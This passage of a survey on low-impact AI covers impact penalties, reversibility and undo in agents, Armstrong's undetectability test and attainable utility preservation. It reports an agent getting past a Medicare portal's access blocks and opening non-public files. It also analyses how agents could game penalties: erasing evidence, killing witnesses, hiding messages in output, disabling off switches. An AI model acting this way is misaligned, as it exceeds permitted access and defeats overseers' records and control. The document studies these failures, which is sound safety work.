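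The second way needs no extra machine. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, explains an effect he had found in an earlier post. An agent is *time-inconsistent* if it would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices. Suppose a robot wants to reach a blue button and is penalized for changes in its ability to press a red one. That ability is valued at 0.9^n when the robot is n steps from the red button. On its way to the blue button, the robot goes from seven steps away from the red one to three, then back to seven. Leaving aside any discount on the penalties themselves, its penalties total 2 × (0.9^3 − 0.9^7), or about 0.50.

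Now suppose the robot can first lock itself out of the red button until turn 15. The lock incurs a penalty of 0.9^7 − 0.9^15, or about 0.27. After that the robot incurs no penalty on the way, because coming closer no longer lets it press the button any sooner. Pressing the red button was never part of the robot's goal, and its route is the same as before. The lock changed only what the robot could have done, yet the total penalty fell by almost half.

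Armstrong concludes that the problem arises because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, not because the stepwise baseline starts afresh at every turn. A penalty on features such as the air pressure in Dhaka does not depend on this, so it creates no such incentive. Rollout values have the same problem if V measures what the agent could achieve. Treating the lock as part of the state of the world makes the agent consistent in theory, but Armstrong notes that it would still put itself in a state where some actions are unavailable.

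### How long an effect stays within reach

No forecast will catch every late effect, so it also matters how long people can still repair the damage. Effects can't spread faster than light, and most that people care about spread far more slowly. While an effect is still confined to a small region, people need to repair only that region.

Suppose oil leaks into the sea and drifts at v = 0.5 metres per second, and a boat that travels at c = 5 metres per second sets out after a delay D. The boat reaches the front of the slick at time

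t = cD / (c − v)

after the leak. If the delay is one hour, this happens after about 67 minutes, two kilometres from the source. If the delay is a day, it happens after nearly 27 hours and 48 kilometres. The distance grows in proportion to the delay, and the area to clean grows with its square if the oil spreads in all directions. When the effect moves as fast as the repairer or faster, as a radio message does, there is no chance of catching it at all.

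An action can be undone for a much shorter time if its effects copy themselves. If one machine starts copying itself and the number doubles every hour, a clean-up team that can destroy a thousand machines an hour has to start within about ten hours. After that, each hour adds more machines than the team can remove. A team that can destroy a million an hour gains only ten more hours. The machines may all still be in one garage at that point, so an effect confined to a small region may already be impossible to undo. The same applies to computer viruses and leaked documents, which programs and people can copy for free.

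### Plans with a way back

Arbital's article on low impact suggests making plans *abortable*. Somebody can stop an abortable plan midway by starting an abort plan prepared in advance, and the abort plan and the part already carried out together have very little impact. For example, if an AI paints a car with self-replicating nanomachines, each machine would contain a quiet self-destruct mechanism.

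One can turn this into a condition on every step. Let a₁, a₂, … be the actions of the plan and b_t the abort plan that begins after step t. The plan is abortable if, for every t, the sequence a₁, …, a_t followed by b_t stays below the permitted impact. A plan to lift a vase and put it back meets this condition, since the robot can lower the vase at any moment. A plan to make an omelette fails it once the robot breaks the first egg. The best the robot can do is break the eggs as late as possible, after checking that it has the other ingredients.

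Abort plans would also make better rollouts than inaction. The jumping agent's abort plan is to land, and a car's abort plan in a bend is to slow down and stop at the roadside. But someone has to find a good abort plan for every step, and if the agent looks for the best one, the penalty again depends on what the agent could do. A highly skilled agent could also regard very drastic plans as abortable because it could make repairs that nobody has asked for.

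The abort plan also has to work. Suppose the self-destruct mechanism fails in one nanomachine in a million, and the machines double every hour. An abort after ten hours will almost certainly destroy them all. After twenty hours there are about a million machines, so about one can be expected to survive, and it would take another twenty hours to replace the rest. This assumes that the failures are independent, which they are not if a copying error disables the mechanism in one machine and all its descendants.

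### Undo in language-model agents

Programs that use language models to carry out computer tasks, with access to files, databases and email, have made undoing actions a practical matter. Computers are well suited to undoing because coarse-graining is built into the hardware. A memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 whatever its individual electrons are doing, so a program that restores every bit has restored everything that matters inside the machine.

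Patil, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind in *GoEX*. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to check the code beforehand. GoEX therefore lets the model act first and gives the user an undo function. For files it can use version control, and for a request to an online service it looks for a second request that reverses the first, such as deleting a message after posting it. Where no reversal exists, GoEX limits possible damage by restricting what the agent may access. Deleting a message does not help once someone has read it, so the undo function works for anything that reaches people only until they see it. Email programs that offer to "undo" sending do so by waiting some seconds before they send the message.

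*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan, Clark and colleagues, 2025) uses undo while its agents are repairing faults in cloud services. If an attempted repair leaves the service worse than before, the system reverts the changes and tries something else. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. This is good evidence that undo makes an agent more useful, but the system can guarantee a return to the earlier state only when its commands can be reliably reversed. It also relies on a measure of the service's health that responds quickly, so it would accept a repair that causes trouble only a month later.

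Developers also cover reversibility in their published rules for model behaviour. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should take special care before potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when it works autonomously, and a pause for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. On long tasks, where waiting takes up a lot of time, Claude can make its choices clear and reversible and keep working. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, models should favour approaches that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, and should ask when the possible side effects are unclear. Neither document gives a formula or a time horizon. The model has to recognise which actions are hard to reverse, which works best when the loss is immediate and obvious, as when a command deletes a folder.

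### Files opened in June

An incident in Australia had none of these features. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* recounts that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until almost three months later.

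| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports the breach to the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models took unintended actions while trying to look up answers. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems missed the breach.

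None of the reports mentions an impact penalty, so the case does not test one, but it does show what a penalty would have had to cover. Opening a file might not change anything on the portal. A measure that compared the portal before and after could have found every document in its place, like the vase, and missed the only lasting difference, which was that someone else now had the contents. A rule about destructive actions might not apply to reading either.

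The delay is just as much of a problem. If the agent took one step every ten seconds, the 84 days until OpenAI notified Services Australia would be about 726,000 steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an effect that far ahead has almost no weight. An undo function couldn't have done much by then either. OpenAI could delete its own copies, but deletion restores secrecy only if nobody has passed the contents on. OpenAI also didn't warn Services Australia until 10 September that the portal had a gap to close.

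## Searching the future for traces of the action

Most of the definitions so far have problems because effects spread and nobody can exactly reverse them. In *Reduced impact AI* (2013), Armstrong uses both facts. Small disturbances get lost in the random motion of matter, while large ones send light into space, where nothing can overtake it. He therefore counts an agent as low-impact if even a very thorough search of the world fifty years later could not show whether the agent had ever existed.

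Armstrong and Levinstein compare this to a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London. If we can't tell from all the evidence available today whether they existed, they probably had very little impact. The question has to be about existence rather than an arbitrary detail. Nobody can tell whether Jack the Ripper had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but his impact was not small.

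### The slice and the two reasoners

In Armstrong's example, a comet is heading for the Earth. Governments have built a laser on the Moon that could vaporise the comet, but they lack the data to aim it. They ask a superintelligent AI, whose goal is to save all humans, for the coordinates. The AI can move around freely. It should hand over the coordinates, turn itself off and do nothing else.

The definition has these parts:

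- X is again the chance event that turns the AI on, and ¬X is its failure.
- B is background knowledge about the world before X.
- The *slice* is the AI's whole future light cone at about 50 years, and S is the data in it: the position and velocity of every particle, with small errors.
- P is an ideal reasoner with almost unlimited time and memory. P′ is the AI's own, limited reasoner, which can only estimate what P would conclude.

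(Armstrong measures the 50 years by clocks moving in all directions, which makes the slice curved. The figures below use a flat slice, 50 years later by the Earth's clocks.)

P would read S and calculate the likelihood ratio

L = P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B)

If L is 1,000, the data are a thousand times more likely with the AI than without it. If L is close to 1, the data hardly show whether the AI was on. The AI estimates the result of this search before it acts, so nobody has to carry it out. It chooses the action with the highest value of E′(U) − λE′(L), where U is the task score, E′ is the average according to P′, and λ is a penalty weight like μ.

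Like the sealed box, a private room keeps people from seeing whether the AI is on. After an hour, the AI's designers overwrite its memory and shake the room vigorously.

The errors in S are essential, because in a deterministic world P could use exact data to run the laws of physics backwards and reconstruct everything. Even tiny errors prevent this in air, because collisions amplify them. An error of one part in 10^20 in a molecule's direction grows to complete uncertainty after about nine collisions, or just over a nanosecond. The AI also changes the weather, but it isn't penalized for this if P can't tell which storms go with X and which with ¬X.

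In the ideal case, using the slice also removes the need to choose how far ahead to look. Any effect the AI has on the world in year 60 must pass through year 50. If every exact state of the slice had the same probability with and without the AI, so would every later event. Errors in S weaken this guarantee, because an effect too small for P to detect could pass through the slice and grow afterwards.

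### A penalty with the wrong sign

Armstrong and Levinstein write the ideal condition as

P(g|X,b) = P(g|¬X,b)

where g is what the slice contains and b is the background knowledge. Their first penalty is the expected size of the difference between the two sides. This is zero when the AI is undetectable, but if g describes the slice completely, it is also close to zero after a takeover, for the same reason as in the formula for twenty billion questions.

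They also worry that P might always detect the AI, however careful it is. In their graded version, P therefore receives a random sample containing a fraction ρ of the slice. R is the smallest ρ at which the expected likelihood ratio, or its inverse, is greater than 10:

R = min { ρ : E′[P(g^ρ|X,b) / P(g^ρ|¬X,b)] > 10, or E′[P(g^ρ|¬X,b) / P(g^ρ|X,b)] > 10 }

An AI that fills the universe with paperclips leaves traces everywhere, so P needs only a tiny sample, whereas it needs a large one for a careful AI that leaves few traces. R is therefore small when the impact is large, so the objective u − μR would reward the AI for leaving as many traces as possible.

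The table shows this with invented numbers. If k clear traces are scattered through the slice, P has to read roughly 1/k of it to find one.

| Plan | Traces | Fraction ρ | 1 − ρ | log₁₀(1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful run | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| News story that people copy widely | 10^9 | 10^-9 | almost 1 | 9 |
| Takeover | 10^40 | 10^-40 | almost 1 | 40 |

Using 1 − ρ as the penalty corrects the sign but hardly distinguishes a news story from a takeover. The logarithm in the last column separates them better. If even the whole slice doesn't shift the odds tenfold, the designer can set ρ to 1, which makes the penalty zero.

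Averaging the likelihood ratio can also give too much weight to a single strong trace. Suppose the only trace is a letter that makes X 10^12 times more likely. A sample of the slice contains the letter with probability ρ, so the expected ratio is about 1 + ρ × 10^12. It passes 10 when ρ is only 9 × 10^-12, and the letter counts as much as a hundred billion ordinary traces. Arbital warns against penalties with a denominator that can come close to zero, because an agent might spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of a huge penalty. Averaging the base-10 logarithm of the ratio avoids this problem in this case. The average is then 12ρ, which reaches 1 when P has read a twelfth of the slice. An average of 1 corresponds to a tenfold shift in the odds.

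The idea of sampling the slice came from conversations between Armstrong and Yudkowsky. *Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) describes an earlier version that has no problem with the sign. It compares the AI with a harmless computer in a similar room, which computes digits of e for a while before someone deletes the program. The AI has low impact if P would need as much data to detect it as to detect the harmless program, using a threshold of 90 to 1 odds for both. The penalty could be log₁₀(ρₑ/ρ), with a minimum of zero, where ρₑ is the fraction that reveals the harmless program.

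This comparison is also the best answer to the worry that P can always find some trace. Both computers give off heat, so the AI isn't penalized for traces that any computer would leave. But Armstrong points out that the AI could cheat by taking over the universe, finding out whether the harmless program ran, and writing the result everywhere, which would make both machines equally easy to detect. He suggests counting only evidence for the harmless program that is not also evidence for the AI. It might be simpler to calculate ρₑ for a world in which the AI was never turned on, since nothing the AI does can change that number.

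### Letting the coordinates out

So far the definition is a complicated way of making the AI do nothing. If it saves the Earth from a comet, P will have no trouble telling that it was on. Armstrong therefore exempts one *output channel*, such as a particular wire, from the penalty. The ratio becomes

P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,Õ,B)

where O is the AI's message. In the comparison world the AI is off, and random fluctuations in a noisy gas happen to type the same message, which is Õ. The laser destroys the comet in both worlds, so the rescue costs the AI nothing. Any other effect still counts.

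The separate symbol Õ is needed because coherent coordinates almost never arise by chance. Given only that the message existed and that X had failed, the most likely explanation under P would be that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had turned the AI on. Õ therefore specifies that the gas produced the message. A commenter doubted that this is enough, because the chance of random noise producing a particular 100-byte message is about 1 in 10^241. It would be more plausible that aliens had manipulated the gas, or that the world is a simulation, and an AI that took such explanations seriously might behave very strangely. The commenter suggested asking for one bit at a time, since noise produces the right bit half the time.

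The exemption also leaves the message unrestricted. The AI could aim the laser so that a comet fragment hits a city, or hide instructions in the last digits of the coordinates. Armstrong accepts this and calls the result an AI with "no back channels", not yet a reduced-impact AI, because the output channel remains dangerous and needs other safeguards.

Commenters asked what this adds to locking the AI in a box with a single wire. One answer was that a physical box gets weaker as the AI gets smarter, whereas a smarter AI gets better at leaving no traces. This is an advantage only if the penalty has no loopholes, because a smarter AI also gets better at finding them.

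Armstrong and Levinstein propose two ways to rely less on the exemption. In the first, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random selector picks one. If the chosen stock outperforms the rest, people announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when the AI is off. The AI must leave the world looking as it would after a lucky guess. This is much safer than exempting whatever message the AI sends, but it works only for results that luck could plausibly have produced.

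The second way uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim the laser. Alice is designed to output the correct x-coordinate and Bob the correct y-coordinate. Each is designed to consider only the case in which the other is off. In that case the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so outputting one correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits. The scheme fails if the two can move around and detect each other, because each would then have to explain away evidence that the other is on.

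### Forty-nine years of freedom

The main objection in the comments on *Reduced impact AI* is that the AI could do anything for 49 years and then spend the last year putting everything back. P would then find the world as it would have been without the AI.

Armstrong replied that the AI would have to move all materials back, recreate decades of art and engineering, and make new people with false memories of long lives. It would also have to catch the light that had already left. If it built mirrors around the solar system to stop the light, it would have to hide the mirrors and whatever it made them from.

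The argument about art and people is weaker than it looks. Because P compares probabilities, the AI only has to create a plausible history whose records agree with one another, not the exact history that would have happened. This would still be an enormous job, but it is less clearly beyond a superintelligence.

The light is a much bigger obstacle. By year 50, the earliest light from the AI's activities is almost 50 light years away. Machines that leave the Earth in year 49 can travel at most one light year by year 50, and a sphere of that radius has 1/125,000 of the volume of the slice. Machines sent earlier still can't catch light that left before them. Mirrors would have to be in place before the AI did anything conspicuous, which isn't possible because building them would be conspicuous. They also wouldn't stop neutrinos or changes in gravity.

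This defence depends on the slice being large enough. If the slice extends only r light years from the Earth, it misses light that left more than r years earlier, so the AI only needs to have restored everything by r years before P looks. With a radius of one light year, the AI must finish by year 49. If the slice reaches only to the orbit of Neptune, about four light hours from the Sun, the AI can delay the restoration until the last few hours. The slice must cover the whole light cone to capture the AI's effects from the start.

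Detection also depends on the amount of error in the data. At a distance of 50 light years, the Earth and the Sun are only about three ten-millionths of a radian apart. If the errors blur directions more than that, a photon's direction alone doesn't show whether it came from the Earth. Armstrong suggested making the data more precise far from the Earth, where hiding is hardest, but this also makes a harmless run easier to detect. A computer that draws 100 watts for an hour gives off enough heat for about 3 × 10^25 infrared photons, and some of them reach space with few collisions to scramble the information they carry.

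One commenter feared that either too much or too little error in the data would be disastrous. With too much, P would miss a takeover, and with too little, every action would be so easy to detect that the penalty might no longer track impact. Armstrong thought the margin was wide, because an AI spreading across the universe would be obvious even in poor data. If the data were too precise, he expected the AI to do nothing but minimise its penalty. That is reassuring only if minimising the penalty is harmless, which is disputed.

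The commenter who raised the reset attack later found a better version. The AI could choose coordinates that break the comet into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth, hiding the planet for 49 years. Because the penalty exempts the output, the dust cloud is also in the comparison world and adds nothing to the AI's penalty. The dust absorbs light from the Earth and gives off heat instead, which destroys most of the detail. The AI then has to restore little more than the Earth. Armstrong called this interesting and said he would have to consider it more. It is probably the strongest attack on the proposal, since it uses irreversibility to erase evidence of what the AI did.

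The graded penalty can also miss effects that begin after year 50. An AI could bury one dormant machine that starts copying itself in year 51. P would detect the machine if it read the whole slice in enough detail, but the penalty would be close to zero because there is only one small trace. Armstrong and the commenter discussed adding a second slice at 60 years, or using the whole interval between the two, but the machine could then be set to start in year 61.

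### Harm without evidence

A trace shows that something happened, but not whether it was good or bad. If a newspaper reports that the AI found a cure for a rare disease, and a billion people save the article, the penalty is large. If the AI secretly poisons a hermit whom nobody knew, the penalty may be almost zero. A commenter noted that the AI could also simulate people without restriction. If those people suffered during the AI's hour in the room, overwriting its memory would remove most of the evidence.

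The penalty also rewards the AI for destroying evidence. Suppose a witness's memory is a million times more likely to exist if the AI was on than if it was off, and the witness had a 1 per cent chance of dying naturally within a year. If the AI kills the witness in a way that looks natural, the death is only 100 times more likely with the AI on. On the logarithmic scale, the penalty falls from 6 to 2. Burning a logbook or editing someone's memories can lower the penalty in the same way. People supervise AI systems largely through records, so this incentive undermines supervision.

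Even if the AI behaves perfectly, people's knowledge that it ran is a trace. Armstrong uses a private room to keep everyone from knowing whether it ran. Where that is impractical, he suggests treating what people learn as part of the exempt output. For example, a camera feed could be exempt, or even the optic nerve of someone who watches the AI. He warns that letting people watch isn't safe, because it gives the AI another way to influence them. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead have a human or a chatbot in the room write a message if the AI fails to start. A sensible message would then no longer reveal that the AI was on.

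Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the AI failed to start, people would probably try again. The comparison world would then contain a very similar AI that started a little later. If that later AI would take over, a takeover by the first one might leave no detectable difference. The definition therefore works only if people don't try again, or if the AI ignores the possibility that they will.

### Whether the news would matter

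A related test measures how *important* it is to know that the AI was on. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong observes that if a superintelligent AI is about to transform the universe, its goal is the most important fact anyone can know, far more important than who the next president will be. If the AI has low impact, other facts about the world should be more informative than whether anyone built it.

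Comparing the importance of facts is difficult. Many are redundant, so one more cat video adds almost no information to the trillions before it. An AI could compress the repetition out of its evidence, but then every remaining bit may be equally important for predicting the exact future. The species of the plant in Armstrong's garden would count as much as the president's name. The test therefore also needs a coarse description of the future.

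Armstrong preferred to look at how the AI changes the importance of *other* facts. His example was a combination of lights and sounds that can take control of a human mind. This weakness matters less than who wins the next election, unless an AI is trying to take over, in which case it matters more. A low-impact AI should not change which facts matter more than others, and Armstrong thought it would be immensely hard to take over the world under that restriction. He had not worked out how to calculate these changes in importance.

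Armstrong and Levinstein give a formula for a simpler version:

R = max |E(u′|f,X) − E(u′|f,¬X)|

Here u′ is any of a large set of utility functions, each of which scores futures by a different standard, and f is any selection from a large set of facts. E(u′|f,X) is the expected score if those facts are true and the AI is on. The utility functions should cover roughly everything people might care about, but none should directly score whether the AI was on. A billion saved newspaper articles then count as an impact only if they change something else of value, and killing the hermit counts if one of the functions depends on whether the hermit lives.

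Including the facts f also removes one reason for the agent to stay ignorant. The robot at the sluice gate escaped a penalty by not looking. But once f includes the fact that the gate is closed, R counts the whole flood, whether or not the robot has looked.

The same feature can bring back saturation. If f may include the position of every air molecule, a twitch of the robot's arm determines where a hurricane strikes, and the penalty is again near its maximum for every action. So the designer has to allow facts about sluice gates and exclude facts about molecules. The utility functions also need a common scale, because multiplying one by a thousand makes its effects count a thousand times as much.

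## Preserving what can still be achieved instead of the state of the world

Armstrong and Levinstein's last formula scores the future by many different standards. Alexander Turner's approach also uses many goals, but it measures how well the agent *could* do at each one if it tried. On this view, an action has a large impact if it changes what the agent can achieve. Moving particles matters only if it makes some goal easier or harder. For example, spilling paint in a factory makes it harder to achieve every goal that needs a clean floor.

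### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned this idea into a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each of which gives rewards for certain states or actions. The agent never pursues these goals, but it estimates how well it could. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward it would get on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes compared with doing nothing (∅):

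Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The size of this number depends on the units of the rewards, so the agent divides it by its total ability when it does nothing:

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

With r as the task reward and μ again as the penalty weight, the agent's reward at each step is

r(s, a) − μ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose the household robot has three auxiliary goals: putting flowers in the vase, reaching its charger, and making a mosaic from the shards of the vase. The robot gets a reward of 1 for achieving each goal, so with a discount of 0.99 per step, a goal that takes n steps has value 0.99^n.

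| Goal | Do nothing | Move the vase aside | Smash the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers in the vase | 0.895 (11 steps) | 0.886 (12 steps) | 0 |
| Reach the charger | 0.810 (21 steps) | 0.810 (21 steps) | 0.794 (23 steps) |
| Mosaic from the shards | 0.725 (32 steps) | 0.725 (32 steps) | 0.732 (31 steps) |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.009 | 0.92 |
| Penalty / Scale | 0 | 0.004 | 0.38 |

Smashing the vase now helps with the mosaic only a little, because the robot could smash it later. With μ = 0.67, smashing is worthwhile only if it brings at least 0.25 more task reward than doing nothing, while moving the vase needs almost no extra reward to be worthwhile.

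The small gain for the mosaic adds to the penalty because the formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. As with relative reachability, penalizing only losses would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown.

Relative reachability is a special case of this method. Its auxiliary goals all have the form "be in state x", and it counts only losses.

### Heat, molecules and the bucket

Lifting the vase turns about 10 joules into heat that nobody can fully recover. A robot's 100-watt-hour battery holds 360,000 joules, so the lift uses less than 0.003 per cent of its energy and does not delay any of the three goals. The displaced air molecules don't matter either, because the route to the charger is the same length wherever they go.

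Chaotic effects also add little to the penalty, because each Q_i is an average over possible futures, so the penalty compares forecasts. A hurricane changes many of these values only if the agent can steer it.

In the comments on Armstrong's post about the bucket of water, Turner wrote that his method "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". He expected a reasonably far-sighted agent to walk around the bucket, because kicking it would change how well the agent could achieve most of its auxiliary goals, and he saw no real risk in leaving the bucket alone. If the agent can see only part of the world, these goals are defined over what its sensors report, so nobody has to decide how to treat molecules. Turner's concern was that the agent should not take power away from people. Armstrong replied that randomly chosen goals might or might not involve the salts in the water, so the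 agent could protect a worthless bucket or kick a precious one.

Krakovna thought the discussion of molecules distracted from Armstrong's main objection. If human preferences determine the auxiliary goals, she wrote, then Turner and Armstrong should agree. Otherwise, the measure may rely on observations that leave out what people care about. The measure can distinguish the valuable bucket from the worthless one if its description of the world includes everything the true human reward depends on, but a designer who doesn't know that reward can't guarantee this. For instance, a camera would show the same picture before the robot spilled the widow's water and after it refilled the bucket from the pool.

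Turner called this a cogent summary and said that the deeper disagreement was about what an impact measure needs to do. Krakovna's argument is convincing if the measure is supposed to protect the widow's water. It is less damaging if the measure only has to stop an agent from gaining power, because almost any set of goals is enough to detect a large change in the agent's energy, tools or freedom to act.

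### Goals about exact microstates

The method still depends on coarse-graining, through the choice of goals. The toy room described earlier, for example, has three macrostates (vase in place, to one side or in pieces), each with a million randomly shuffled microstates.

Suppose first that each auxiliary goal gives every *macrostate* a random score between 0 and 1. While the vase is whole, the robot can keep the room in the highest-scoring of the three macrostates, whose score averages 0.75. After it smashes the vase, it is stuck in one macrostate, whose score averages 0.5. The scaled penalty is therefore about a third.

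Now suppose each goal gives every *microstate* a random score. The robot can't choose among microstates, so it can only get the average of a million random scores from a macrostate. These averages typically lie within about 0.0003 of 0.5. Being stuck with the shards then barely lowers the score the robot can achieve, so the penalty for smashing the vase falls to about 0.0005.

The penalty saturates again with a different set of microstate goals. Suppose there is one goal for reaching each exact microstate, and the room follows deterministic laws that the agent can predict perfectly. The microstates the agent can reach after any action almost certainly don't overlap with those it could reach after doing nothing. It therefore loses every goal it could have achieved and gains about as many others, so the penalty is about twice the Scale for every action, however careful.

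Turner's suggestion of scoring sensor readings avoids this in practice because a camera can't detect individual molecules, but the sensors then do the coarse-graining.

### Five small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids. In the first three, the agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, or disable its off switch, respectively. In the other two, it should not put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or stop a pallet on its way to a person.

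The experiments used 30 auxiliary goals. Each goal gave every state a random score between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about crates or people. The agent learned the values over 6,000 episodes, and most versions then used a perfect model to plan nine steps ahead. "Passes" in the table means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
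|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Compares only one step ahead | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Never-acted baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Counts losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
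| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The version that looks only one step ahead fails the off switch test because the method defines ability as what the agent could achieve if it pursued a goal from then on. Suppose one goal gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the agent is on, with a discount of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, the value is 250. If it does nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so the value is 249 and the penalty is only 1. An inaction rollout compares staying on with actually being shut down, so the difference is about 250.

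Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, so an agent that preserves a few of these abilities tends to preserve the one people want. This is plausible, but each state in these grids is little more than the positions of a few objects, so the random goals could depend only on things the designers had already included.

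The tests also do not show that ability is a better measure than reachability. In them, relative reachability used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also counted gains.

### SafeLife

At the end of 2019, it was unclear whether these methods would work in larger environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper concluded that attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments.

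Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used this test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The agent moves around a grid with billions of possible states and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns that the agent should leave alone, but its task reward does not depend on them. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with where they would have been if the agent had never acted.

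Learning the values of many random goals would have taken far too long, so the agent used a single auxiliary goal. It moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, which became the reward for that goal. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could pursue the goal. It then trained on its task with the penalty, for 3.9 million steps in the basic setup.

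The table compares the results with those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

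These results are better evidence than those from the small grids, since the world was complicated and the agent had no perfect model of it. But the researchers generally tested the agents in the same environments used for training. In the first task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training environments, although the penalty still helped. Increasing the penalty eventually made the agent stop moving.

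A simpler penalty on the difference from the starting grid often worked better where the green patterns stayed still. In the second and third tasks, it caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation but earned less reward. In the fourth task, where new cells kept appearing, an agent with this penalty usually earned no reward, as one would expect when the baseline is the starting state.

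It is still unclear why a single goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any one goal could be used to detect the damage. But when they replaced the learned goal with a random combination of what the agent saw, side effects fell substantially only in the fourth task. The choice of goal therefore mattered, even though nobody had picked the learned goal by hand.

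### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the similar idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the robot breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The method therefore adds a reward for being able to complete an unknown future task. In the simplest version, the future task is to reach a randomly chosen state, and the reward for task i is the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent would need. Some earlier methods used only the reward for returning to the starting state, which is the special case with one possible future task.

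On its own, this reward would make the agent take the sushi away from the customer, because some future tasks need an uneaten dish. The method prevents this with an imaginary second agent, which starts from the world in which the first agent never acted. Both try to complete the future task, and the real agent gets the reward only when both have finished. If they need n and n′ steps, the reward is

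γ^max(n, n′)

Suppose the imaginary agent needs 10 steps and γ is 0.99. If the real agent also needs 10, the reward is 0.90. If a side effect raises that to 30, the reward falls to 0.74. If the real agent could finish in 5, the reward stays at 0.90, so it gains nothing by preparing for future tasks. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the imaginary agent can't complete any task that needs the dish, so the real agent gains nothing by taking it.

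In a deterministic world, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The main advance is that the penalty is now derived from a reason to care about side effects, rather than chosen because it happened to work in tests. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) similarly describes the problem as a game in which the agent learns its true objective only later and must stay able to pursue a range of plausible ones.

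The proof that the agent has no incentive to interfere also covers only deterministic worlds, and the agent can have that incentive when outcomes are random. If a task takes 10 or 30 steps by default, with equal probability and independently for the two agents, the slower of the two needs 30 steps three times out of four, and the average reward is 0.78. If the real agent makes its own task always take 10 steps, the average rises to 0.82. It can therefore gain by making its surroundings less random, much like the agent that steadied the weather.

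### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) makes low impact one of five parts of the objective for a corrigible agent, which lets people correct it or switch it off. The other four parts are deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and doing the task. The parts are weighted so that the safety parts outweigh the task.

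Nayebi measures impact as the average change in the values the agent expects for a set of auxiliary functions. This measure applies when the agent can't observe the whole state of the world, but it differs from Turner's method in two ways. First, the functions score states directly, so they measure an ability only if the designer includes a function for it, such as one that scores whether the off switch works. Second, the model assumes that doing nothing leaves the world as it is. In a world that changes by itself, the agent would therefore have the same incentive to interfere as under the starting-state baseline.

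Nayebi's main theorem covers a single round in which the agent can act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a person's permission, or turn itself off. Nayebi proves that the best policy is to wait and tell the truth. The result is stronger for deference than for low impact, because the agent's first move is only to ask.

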